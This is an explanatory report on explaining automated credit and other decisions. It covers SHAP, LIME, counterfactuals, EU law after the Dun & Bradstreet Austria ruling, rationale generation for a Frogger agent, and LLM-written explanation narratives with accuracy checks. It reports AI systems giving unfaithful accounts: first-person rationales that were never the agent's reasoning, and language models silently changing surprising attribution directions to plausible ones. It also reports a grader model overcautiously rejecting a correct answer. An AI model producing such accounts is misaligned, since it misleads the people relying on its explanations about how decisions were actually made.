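The most popular way of dividing up a score like this comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share the winnings of a group whose members contribute unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied his idea to machine learning in a method called SHAP. One starts from the baseline, adds the applicant's factors one at a time, and notes how much the score rises as each is added. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over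 every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of factor i and n is the number of factors. The sum runs over every group S of factors that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of factors in S. v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest stay at the baseline. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

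With two factors there are only two orders. If low income comes first it adds 0, and then short history adds 30. If short history comes first it adds 10, and then low income adds 20. The averages are:

- Low income: (0 + 20) / 2 = 10
- Short credit history: (30 + 10) / 2 = 20

The shares add up to 30, the applicant's whole score, as Shapley values always do. A factor that never changes the score gets nothing, and factors that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares. Shapley proved that no other rule has these properties and also gives consistent results when two games are added together. This is a good argument for using his method if a score has to be divided. But the method assigns 10 of the 20 joint points to income because an equal split is a fair way to share winnings, not because anything in the model divides the points that way.

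The lender could instead remove one factor at a time from the actual application. Removing the low income lowers the score by 20, from 30 to 10. Removing the short history lowers it by 30, from 30 to 0. These drops add up to 50, more than the applicant's score, because the joint points count towards both. Both drops are still correct, since each measures what would happen if only that factor were different.

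### Three letters to the same applicant

The lender could also leave out the numbers and give a counterfactual explanation, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Software searches for an application that is as similar as possible to the real one but gets the other result. In this example, an adequate income would lower the score to 10, and a long credit history would lower it to 0. Both are below 25, so either change alone would get him the loan.

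The lender could now write three different letters, all of them true. Using Shapley values, it would tell the applicant that his credit history counted twice as much as his income. If it removed one factor at a time, it would put the ratio at three to two. Using counterfactuals, it would tell him that fixing either problem would be enough.

The last letter is the most useful to an applicant who wants to reapply. He can lengthen his credit history only by waiting, but he might find a better-paid job next month. The Shapley values could even mislead him. Suppose the cut-off were 15 instead of 25. A higher income would lower his score from 30 to 10, and he would get the loan. But he might subtract the 10 points for income from 30, get 20, and conclude that a higher income would not be enough.

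Counterfactuals are less useful to someone who suspects discrimination. Many different changes would usually reverse a refusal, and a lender can choose which to mention. "You would have been approved with a higher income" might be true of an applicant whose score was also affected by something the lender would rather not discuss. Finding a counterfactual also requires a definition of "similar", so somebody has to decide how many months of credit history are equivalent to a thousand dollars of income. Two lenders with the same model could decide differently and give different advice.

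Under Regulation B, the lender could avoid most of this by writing "income" and "length of credit history", which is accurate whichever method it uses. The choice of method matters more when a model has dozens of factors and the notice has room for about four. But even with two factors, a lender that added each one separately to the baseline would find that low income contributed nothing, and might leave it out of the notice. Yet this applicant would have been approved with an adequate income, so low income seems clearly to be a principal reason.

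### Running a model without one of its inputs

The worked example has a convenient baseline, but in a real model someone has to decide what it means to leave a factor out, because most scoring programs will not run if a value such as income is missing. Software usually fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the results. If it ignores the rest of the application when filling each gap, it can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history.

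It can avoid this by using only values that fit the rest of the application. However, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that this version can give a share to an input the model ignores, because that input tends to accompany one the model uses. A US lender should be wary of this version, since the lender is allowed to list only factors that its system actually scored.

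Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, recommend a version of the decomposition that compares the refused applicant with a single reference point. This makes the comparison explicit and avoids averaging over imaginary people. The lender still has to choose the reference point, much as it has to choose a comparison group for a scorecard.

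The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the number of factors. Two factors form four groups, counting the empty one, but twenty form more than a million. For many kinds of model, the software therefore estimates the shares from a sample of the groups.

### Explaining a simpler model instead

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, is one way of fitting a simple stand-in to a model's behaviour near one applicant's case. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", and "model-agnostic" means that the method works without access to the inside of the model. It has four steps:

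1. Create many altered copies of the application.
2. Run the real model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Fit a simple model, typically a weighted sum of a few factors, to the results, and report its weights as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the real model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is the weight for its similarity to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

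The fourth step can go wrong even in the tiny loan example. No weighted sum can reproduce the table exactly, because the two factors have a joint effect. If all four rows count equally, the best fit is:

score = −5 + 10 × low income + 20 × short history

where each factor is 1 if present and 0 if not. This gives −5, 5, 15 and 25 for the four rows, so every score is wrong by 5 points. Now suppose we count the applicant and the two cases that differ from him in one respect, and give almost no weight to the baseline case, which differs in both. The best fit becomes practically:

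score = −20 + 20 × low income + 30 × short history

The second formula is right for the three cases counted as local, but it gives −20 for the baseline applicant, whose real score is 0. The first formula's weights match the Shapley values, and the second's match the one-at-a-time results. The lender can switch between the two formulas by changing how similar a case must be to count as local.

Both formulas also get all four decisions right, although they weigh the factors differently. A lender that checked only whether the stand-in gives the same decisions as the real model would find perfect agreement with either formula. Comparing the scores as well would be a better test. The lender should also change the factors named in the letter, one at a time and together, and check that the real model's score moves as the explanation implies.

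Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a simple stand-in may not be faithful to a model that behaves in a complicated way even among similar cases. This is a concern in lending, where a small difference in one factor may matter a great deal for some applicants and not at all for others. LIME also alters the copies at random, so running it twice on the same application can give different answers. And someone who wants to conceal a factor can build a system that prevents such methods from revealing it.

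### How often the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure how far such methods differ in practice. The researchers interviewed data scientists, who counted explanations as disagreeing if, for example, they named different factors as most important, ranked the same factors differently, or differed on whether a factor raised or lowered the result. The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets, one of which contained German credit applications, and found that the methods often disagreed. When shown conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, many data scientists fell back on rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

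Newer work on credit models has found that even a single method can give inconsistent explanations. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Imbalanced Credit Scoring Datasets*, used data on UK mortgages from 2016 to 2020 and reduced the already small share of defaulters in steps. The explanations from both LIME and SHAP became less stable as defaulters became rarer, and two other credit datasets gave similar results. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, studied a model of credit-card defaults and found that the consistency of SHAP's explanations depended on how important a factor was to the model. Consistency matters because a small change in a factor's ranking can determine whether it appears in the notice to the applicant.

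When two methods disagree because they answer different questions, as in the worked example, a lender can decide which question the applicant needs answered and tell him which one it chose. An explanation that changes because the software drew a different random sample is unreliable, and the lender should not send it. Neither response prevents a lender from trying several methods and keeping the one that produces the reasons it is most comfortable giving. The official interpretation offers only limited protection, because it allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two scorecard methods, and those two can disagree with each other.

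### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should avoid approximate explanations by using models that people can read directly, such as scorecards and short lists of rules. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some cases, and the applicant can't tell whether his is one of them.

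Rudin denies that using a readable model usually means worse predictions. In one of her examples, three rules using only age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in US courts. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO and several universities asked teams to build a black-box model of loan repayment and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that predicted repayment about as accurately as the black boxes the team had tried.

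The main reply is that complicated models predict better in some settings, and that small differences matter to a lender with millions of customers. Some of the benefit may go to applicants whom a cruder model would wrongly refuse. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight datasets. Several methods that combine many models did better than logistic regression, which is the lending industry's standard technique and one of the easier ones to interpret.

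Rudin answers that readable models can do better than logistic regression. When the data consist of meaningful items such as income and past defaults, she expects that preparing the data carefully will remove most of the gap in accuracy. Many models often predict about equally well on such data, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. She concedes that finding it can take a lot of computing power and expertise.

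This claim is about what usually happens, and nobody can settle it for every lender at once. But a lender can test it on its own records by building both kinds of model and comparing their performance. Rudin has suggested that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if a readable model performs equally well. Her case seems strong for ordinary consumer loans, where the inputs are mostly meaningful and the law already requires accurate reasons. It would be weaker if a lender could show that its complicated model approves many reliable borrowers whom every readable model rejects.

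A lender with a readable model still has to choose between reasons. The scorecard above is as readable as a model can be, yet the applicant's main shortfall depended on whom the lender compared him with. But the lender can show people a readable model itself. The applicant would learn more from the four-row table than from any of the three letters, though Regulation B doesn't require the lender to send him the table.

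## A refused phone contract: what European law requires

A lender in the United States can meet its duty to a refused applicant with four short phrases. In the European Union, a company that leaves such a decision to a computer must also explain how it used the person's data. The leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (*CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) delivered on 27 February 2025. The customer had received an explanation that seemed to contradict the decision.

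### Ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a woman identified in the court papers as CK. The contract would have cost 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret. It had already given her the score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for CK to understand how D&B had arrived at the score.

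CK had won, but she still had no explanation. She asked the City of Vienna, the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment, to make D&B comply. The city refused, saying that D&B had already met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing new since the judgment. CK then sued the city in the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the information D&B had sent her, including the score, showed her credit standing as very good, even though the assessment behind the phone contract refusal had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month.

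The CJEU did not decide how this happened. D&B may have calculated several scores for different purposes and sent CK the wrong one, or it may have described a calculation that had nothing to do with the refusal. Either way, "equal weighting" would not explain why the operator turned her down. The phrase also shows that a false account of a decision can be a technical-sounding statement about a formula, not only a story in the style of a loan officer's letter.

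### Why the credit agency has to answer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights against decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 allows these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, give her point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

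The CJEU held on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned Germany's best-known credit agency and a person who had failed to get a loan after receiving a poor score. The court rejected the argument that the agency only supplies a number and the bank or phone company makes the decision. If the court had accepted that argument, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the lender would have been unable to give one because it doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

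The CJEU had put CK's case on hold until it decided *SCHUFA*. It then asked the Vienna court whether it still needed an answer, and the Vienna court said it did. *SCHUFA* had established that an agency can owe an explanation, but not what the explanation has to contain.

### What the expert wanted to see

The Vienna court had to determine exactly what D&B must hand over, so it appointed an expert. In the expert's view, CK needed at least:

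- the personal data that D&B had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor;
- the precise intervals within which different data receive the same value (whether everyone aged 25 to 34 counts the same, for instance).

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's, to let her check the rest.

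An invented example shows why she would need other people's scores for that. Suppose an agency rates a customer's age and address from 0 to 100. She gets 80 for age, 40 for address and a final score of 60. At least two formulas give this result:

- Equal weighting: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60
- Address only: 40 + 20 = 60

She can't tell from her own score whether her age counted. Suppose another customer gets 40 for both age and address. Equal weighting would give him 40, but the address-only formula would give him 60, so his real score rules out at least one of them. An agency that wanted to mislead her could still invent a more complicated formula that fits both customers, but this would be much harder with a year's worth of customers. The list only works as a test if it includes the data behind each score, and those data belong to other people, who also have privacy rights.

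The Vienna court thought that no one could verify D&B's account without the expert's whole package. It reasoned that the right to information would be useless without some means of verification, since any company could give incorrect information.

### "Actually applied"

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The regulation explicitly mentions one only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding in itself. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) concluded that people could claim only general information about how a system works. *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) replied that information about the logic of a decision has to be meaningful to the person it affects, which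 amounts to a right to an explanation.

The CJEU ruled that there is "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it gave. It first compared the official translations of "meaningful". The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian one means relevant, and the Spanish and Polish texts emphasise the importance of the information. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other. For "logic", they noted that the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles".

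The CJEU relied most on the purpose of the right. People need the information to contest the decision, and they can't do this properly unless they understand "the reasons which led to that decision". In Davidson's terms, these are reasons that helped cause the decision. CK could not usefully contest a refusal by attacking considerations that had no part in it. The court therefore held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

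The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex mathematical formula does not meet this requirement, so D&B could not have met its duty by sending CK the formula from the expert's list. A detailed description of every step is not enough either. A company also cannot refuse on the grounds that its method is too complicated to explain. The CFPB took the same position on American lenders in its withdrawn circular, but the CJEU's interpretation binds national courts across the EU.

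A company can therefore fail by disclosing accurate technical details that the customer can't use, or by inventing an easily understood story that doesn't describe what the company did. Accuracy and clarity are separate demands in NIST's principles, but a European company has to meet both in the same text. A "justification" in the ISO/IEC draft's sense would not be enough, because it need not describe the procedure that D&B applied.

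Many possible explanations fall between a full formula and a fabrication. The word "principles" suggests that a company may describe its method in general terms, but the CJEU did not specify how general. The court said that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used. A bare list of those data would presumably fall short, since the company must also explain the procedure, but national courts will have to decide how much it may leave out.

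The duty to explain also does not include a duty to justify, so D&B would not have to show that judging people by their address is fair. CK could argue that it is unfair when she contested the decision, and she could do so much more easily if she knew that her address had counted against her.

### Telling the customer what would have changed the result

The CJEU did say, as an example, that for a credit profile like CK's the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judges do not use the term. D&B might tell her, for instance, that she would have passed if her address had been in another district and her other details the same.

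A statement like this can be true of the real formula and still fit in one sentence, so it avoids both kinds of failure. Anyone who can rerun the scoring program with a different address can also check it fairly easily. To check the claim of "equal weighting", they would have to read the formula or compare many customers.

Like an American lender, D&B could pick the least embarrassing change to disclose. It might mention only CK's address even if her sex, which is also on the expert's list, had counted against her. The judgment's wording offers some protection. It refers to a variation in "the personal data taken into account", which most naturally means all the data the agency used, not one item of its choice. On that reading, D&B would have to tell CK what difference her sex made. The CJEU left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would suffice, so a company can't assume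 that a single convenient counterfactual always will.

### Who can check the explanation

The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the customer can determine that the decision "was actually based on the information provided". The CJEU answered this question together with two others, without quite addressing it. The judgment's discussion of accuracy concerns the customer's personal data, which a different part of Article 15 entitles her to see. CK can therefore check that D&B has her correct date of birth, but this does not tell her whether D&B used it in the way it claims.

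If D&B had not given her the credit profile that the phone operator relied on, she was entitled to see it, because a profile that a company generates about someone is also that person's data. If the profile differed from the result that D&B attributed to equal weighting, D&B had to explain the difference as part of the "meaningful information".

But CK could point to a contradiction only because the false or mistaken account didn't match the refusal. If D&B had sent her a low score and attributed it to equal weighting, nothing in the letter would have looked wrong. A company that invents an explanation will normally invent one that fits the decision, so most people who receive a rationalisation will find no discrepancy to complain about.

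The judgment's section on trade secrets provides a possible remedy. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit this, because the interests have to be weighed case by case and a country can't fix the outcome in advance. A company that claims secrecy, or that says the information includes other people's data, must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the customer may see.

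This means that someone other than D&B could examine the formula and the comparison scores, even if CK never did, and carry out the test that the expert had in mind without revealing anyone else's data to her. However, the CJEU told them to weigh the interests involved and did not say that they must also test whether the explanation is true, although the Vienna court had raised this possibility. The GDPR lets supervisory authorities demand all the information they need for their work, so they can test the explanation, but they may not do so. In CK's own case, the City of Vienna accepted that D&B had complied even though the company had added nothing to an account that a court had already found inadequate.

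Regulators punish companies for failing to explain automated decisions. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of 492,000 euros against a financial company whose automated system had rejected credit-card applications from people with good credit standing. The company had not given them adequate reasons when they asked. An authority can often tell that an explanation is inadequate by reading it, but to discover that a clear and sensible explanation is false, it has to examine the model, and it needs a reason to think that this is worth doing.

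### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a second right to an explanation. RGPD's *Article 86* reproduces the text. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk systems, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud.

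Article 86 is broader than the GDPR right in one respect, because it does not require the computer to have decided alone. It could apply when a bank employee considers a score and then makes up her own mind. The bank would have to explain the role of the score and the main elements of her decision, and it would probably have to ask her what those elements were. The explanation would then combine an accurate account of the software with a human self-report, which would have all the weaknesses that psychologists have found in such reports.

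In other respects the new right is narrower. It covers only the systems on the list, and a simple formula written by people may not count as AI, whereas the GDPR applies to either. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that the new right also doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right. An article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues for these reasons that Article 86 may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

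The duty falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. This definition fits a bank that runs its own scoring model better than it fits CK's case. If D&B ran the system and sold only the score, the phone operator made the decision but arguably did not use the system. The gap that the CJEU closed in *SCHUFA* might therefore reopen under the AI Act, although CK could still rely on the GDPR.

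Article 86 also lacks the words "actually applied", which the CJEU added when interpreting the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Since the CJEU based its GDPR requirement on the same purpose, it would have good grounds to read Article 86 the same way.

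### When Article 86 applies

The starting date is not entirely clear. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer guide from Austria's Sozialministerium, gave it as 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act as a whole still began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying high-risk systems, and the main obligations for those systems, will not apply to systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

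The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms that the legislators did not postpone Article 86. Someone refused credit by a bank this autumn could argue that she already has the right to an explanation, since credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses. The bank could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

The bank could also rely on the amended Article 111(2). It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules take effect only if someone significantly changes the design after that date. Read literally, this exempts every private credit-scoring system now in use, and a lender that made no such change could avoid Article 86 well beyond December 2027. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) The European Parliament and Council say the exemption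 is meant to spare providers new requirements and certification, so a court might hesitate to use it against a refused applicant. But the bank's position looks stronger for now, and an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The 2026 amendments do not change CK's right. They leave the GDPR unamended and restate that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, except through two articles on using personal data to correct bias and to develop AI under official supervision.

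The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate bill. The bill is part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider plan to simplify the EU's digital laws that the Commission presented in November 2025 (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). As proposed, it would not change the wording of Article 15(1)(h). It would reword Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make such decisions easier to defend as lawful, but companies would still have to explain them.

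Another proposed change, which could matter more to someone in CK's position, would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. CK obtained her ruling through an access request, and a credit agency might claim that a customer who only wants material for a dispute about a phone contract is abusing the right. The customer would have a good answer, because the CJEU held in CK's case that the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to enable people to contest automated decisions.

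## A game-playing program taught to explain itself like a person

European law requires a company to describe the procedure it actually applied. Some researchers have built programs whose explanations aren't derived from the procedure the program used, because users often get little from a description of that procedure.

### A separate route to the same conclusion

The idea goes back to expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists to problems such as diagnosing a fault. These programs typically explained a result by listing the steps they had taken. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, objected that such a trace suited the engineers who maintained the system far better than the people who used it. They thought a good explanation might have to reorganise the reasoning and add information that the system had never needed. The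 line of explanation could therefore differ from the line of reasoning, and they used a separate problem-solving process to construct the explanation.

Suppose a repair program diagnoses a worn fuel pump by eliminating forty other possible faults in whatever order is quickest to compute. A mechanic would rather read that a worn pump lowers the fuel pressure, which makes the car stall on hills. He can check this explanation against the car, so it is useful to him even if the program never used it. But to decide whether to trust the program with the next car, he needs to know how it actually reached its answer.

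### Learning what players say

Wick and Thompson's explanations at least had to support the conclusion. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, wanted a program to explain its behaviour as a person would have explained it. They used the arcade game *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, where it hops between floating logs. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, describe a fuller version of the method:

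1. People play the game, which pauses after each move while they say aloud why they made it. Software transcribes what they say, and they can correct the text. Sixty players supplied more than 2,000 explained moves.
2. A neural network learns from these examples to turn a description of the board and a move into a sentence, much as translation software of the time turned French into English.
3. The researchers give the network a new board and a move, and it produces a sentence in the first person.

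The earlier version had only 12 players and 225 explained moves, so the team wrote a grammar that generated more sentences in the same style. On three maps, the network's sentence matched the grammar's rule for the situation in 69% to 80% of test cases, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. This accuracy is agreement with what a player would probably have said, and nobody compared the sentences with the game-playing program's calculations.

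### One move to the left

The game-playing program learned by a standard method called Q-learning. It keeps a table with a number Q for every combination of a situation s and a move a, which estimates the reward that will follow. After each move in training, it adjusts the number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the moves available there. γ sets how much weight future rewards get, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Once trained, the program looks up the estimates for its situation and makes the move with the highest one.

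Say the numbers are 6.4 for left, 3.0 for right, 2.1 for up and 1.2 for down (invented figures). The program moves left. For one leftward move, the rationale network produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." Its input was the squares around the frog, the frog's position, the number of lives left and the move, but not the four numbers. If the program had moved left at random or because of a programming error, the network would have had the same input and produced the same sentence.

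The 2019 user studies relied on this independence. Participants watched moves made by human players, and the team fed those moves into the network to generate explanations. The participants therefore judged explanations of why "the agent" had made the moves, although no program had chosen them.

The sentence about the log could still be partly right about a trained program. The program's number for left is high because moving left in that situation tended to lead to rewards, and catching a log may well have been why. The program and the players learned the same game, so the things a player would mention will often have shaped the program's numbers too. I expect such explanations to be wrong mostly when the program does something strange, perhaps because it rarely met the situation in training. Those are also the cases where people most want an explanation.

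### What people liked

In the first user study, Ehsan and colleagues asked 53 people to imagine that they were trapped in a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch food. Participants watched videos of three robots that behaved identically, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. One used the network's sentences, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical values. When participants ranked the robots by how satisfying their explanations were, they placed the one with the network's sentences significantly above the one that announced its moves, and that one significantly above the one with the numbers.

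The 2019 paper reports two more studies. In one, 128 people watched five moves, each with three explanations: one from the network, one the researchers had picked as the best human explanation, and one drawn at random from the players' sentences. They used five-point scales to rate each explanation on four statements, such as "This rationale helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did." The network's sentences scored well above the random ones and below the best human ones.

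In the other study, 65 people compared two versions of the network. The "focused-view" version received only a 7 × 7 window around the frog, which was all the game-playing program needed. The "complete-view" version received the whole board and tended to produce longer sentences with more apparent planning. The complete view gave 48 people more confidence in the agent, while 15 chose the focused view. People preferred the complete view by similar margins for explaining mistakes and unexpected behaviour. Ehsan and Riedl (2020) write in *Human-centered Explainable AI* that they expected the complete-view version to use information "that the algorithm is not considering". The explanations most people preferred were therefore further from what the program could have based its moves on.

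None of these studies included an accurate explanation in plain language. The numbers may have been closer to the program's calculations, but hardly anyone could have used them, and a random sentence may not have been about the right part of the board. The results show that people like fluent, relevant explanations, but not that they would prefer them to accurate ones that were just as easy to read.

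### What a rationale claims

In their first paper on the method, Ehsan and colleagues wrote that rationalisations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process", although they must give some insight into what the agent is doing. They accepted less accuracy in exchange for speed, and recommended adding other methods when someone needs a deeper explanation. By 2019 they had renamed the method "rationale generation", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses.

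They defend the method by arguing that people communicate well by offering plausible motives, even when they have no conscious access to how they decided. Nisbett and Wilson had described much the same habit as a source of false explanations. The habit may do little harm when someone working beside a robot needs a quick, friendly description of what is going on. But the 2019 paper also claims that rationales provide insights into *why* the agent made a decision, and the method can't support this because the network has no information about the decision except the situation and the result.

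At least one participant took the sentences as a guide to the agent's reasoning. He preferred the complete view after a mistake because he could then "fix a problem within that reasoning", but the agent had never done the reasoning that the sentences described.

Readers are more likely to make this mistake because the sentences are in the first person. The players who supplied the original sentences spoke immediately after moving, which is close to the conditions under which Ericsson and Simon expect people to report accurately what they were attending to. A player who said "I moved left to reach the log" could remember looking at the log. The network copies his wording but has no memory of the program's move to report. The researchers could have avoided the false claim by writing "A player in this position would often move left to reach the next log". That wording would probably have been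 less appealing, since one participant said that the robot with the network's sentences "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

### From a score to a letter

Newer systems write the explanation from a record of the computation. A model makes a prediction, a method such as SHAP divides it among the inputs, and a language model turns the numbers into prose. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4 and called the results XAIstories. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, built a similar system with GPT-4o. In one of their examples, 2,090 square feet of living space added 16,382.07 dollars to the predicted price of a house in the attribution, and the text says that the space added about $16,400. Unlike a Frogger sentence, which has no such record to match, this narrative rationale matches its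 source.

Errors can still enter at every step. The attribution may describe the model wrongly, or may not address what the reader wants to know, as with the refused loan. These systems usually pass on only the largest attributions, often three or four, so the text may omit many small influences that together mattered. The language model can then copy something wrongly. Martens and colleagues print a sample story in which the applicant lives in his own house, although his profile lists his housing as rented.

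The language model can also add explanations that the numbers don't contain, and it often does so on request. Martens and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a "plausible, fluent story" about why the predictive model could have made its prediction. That is a strange request if the aim is to report what happened, because a plausible story may not be accurate.

### Checking the letter against the numbers

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed an automatic check. A second language model reads the text and extracts each factor's value, its direction (whether it raised or lowered the score) and its importance rank. Ordinary software compares these with the original table and calculates separately the proportion of values, directions and ranks that the text got right.

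The invented loan from the start of this report shows how the check works. The applicant's two defaults added 0.3 to his risk score, his low income added 0.2, and his stable job took off 0.1. Suppose a language model writes:

> Your income of 900 euros was the main reason for the refusal, followed by your two recent defaults. Your employment also counted against you.

Both values are correct, so the letter gets 100% for values. It gets 67% for direction, because his job actually helped him, and 33% for order, because swapping income and defaults puts two factors out of place.

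None of these scores measures the size of a contribution, so the letter could call his income "overwhelmingly" important without losing a point. Explingo's checker is stricter because it also compares any stated amounts with the attribution.

Language models were already good at this task in 2024 when the table was accurate. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had four models write 60 texts each, and the models got at least 96% of the directions and at least 82% of the order right. The researchers also wrote 60 texts themselves and got about 97% of the directions and 94% to 97% of the order right. Their checker flagged all 60 texts based on deliberately scrambled tables, and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct texts.

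Zytek and colleagues also had a language model grade the texts. Without sample texts to imitate, their system averaged between 3.9 and 4 out of 4 for accuracy, depending on the prompt. With samples, the style improved but accuracy fell to between 3.1 and 3.8.

Grading errors account for some of that fall. The grader had agreed with human labels in 48 of 50 test cases, but it also rejected a correct sentence about a mushroom. The sentence said that the mushroom's broad gills and lack of odour made it more likely to be poisonous, which matched the attributions. Zytek and colleagues speculate that the grader was being cautious about a dangerous subject. They also suggest using the grader to hide poor explanations from users, so a similar mistake could hide a true explanation.

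### When the true reason sounds wrong

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then reversed every direction in the tables before giving them to the language models. To describe these tables faithfully, the models would have had to write, for example, that scoring goals had hurt a football team's chance of producing the man of the match. But they changed 15% to 31% of the directions back to the original, more sensible ones. In the student data, they did this most often with past failures, which are hard to present as an advantage.

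A real model can also learn a surprising pattern, either because the pattern exists or because something is wrong with the model. A text that corrects the pattern without notice hides the information a reader would most need.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found the same tendency without reversing anything. They took 400 people from datasets on credit, employment and education whom models had classified unfavourably, and had five language models write to each of them about the three most important factors. The table gives the percentage of statements that matched the input.

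| Language model | Values | Directions | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

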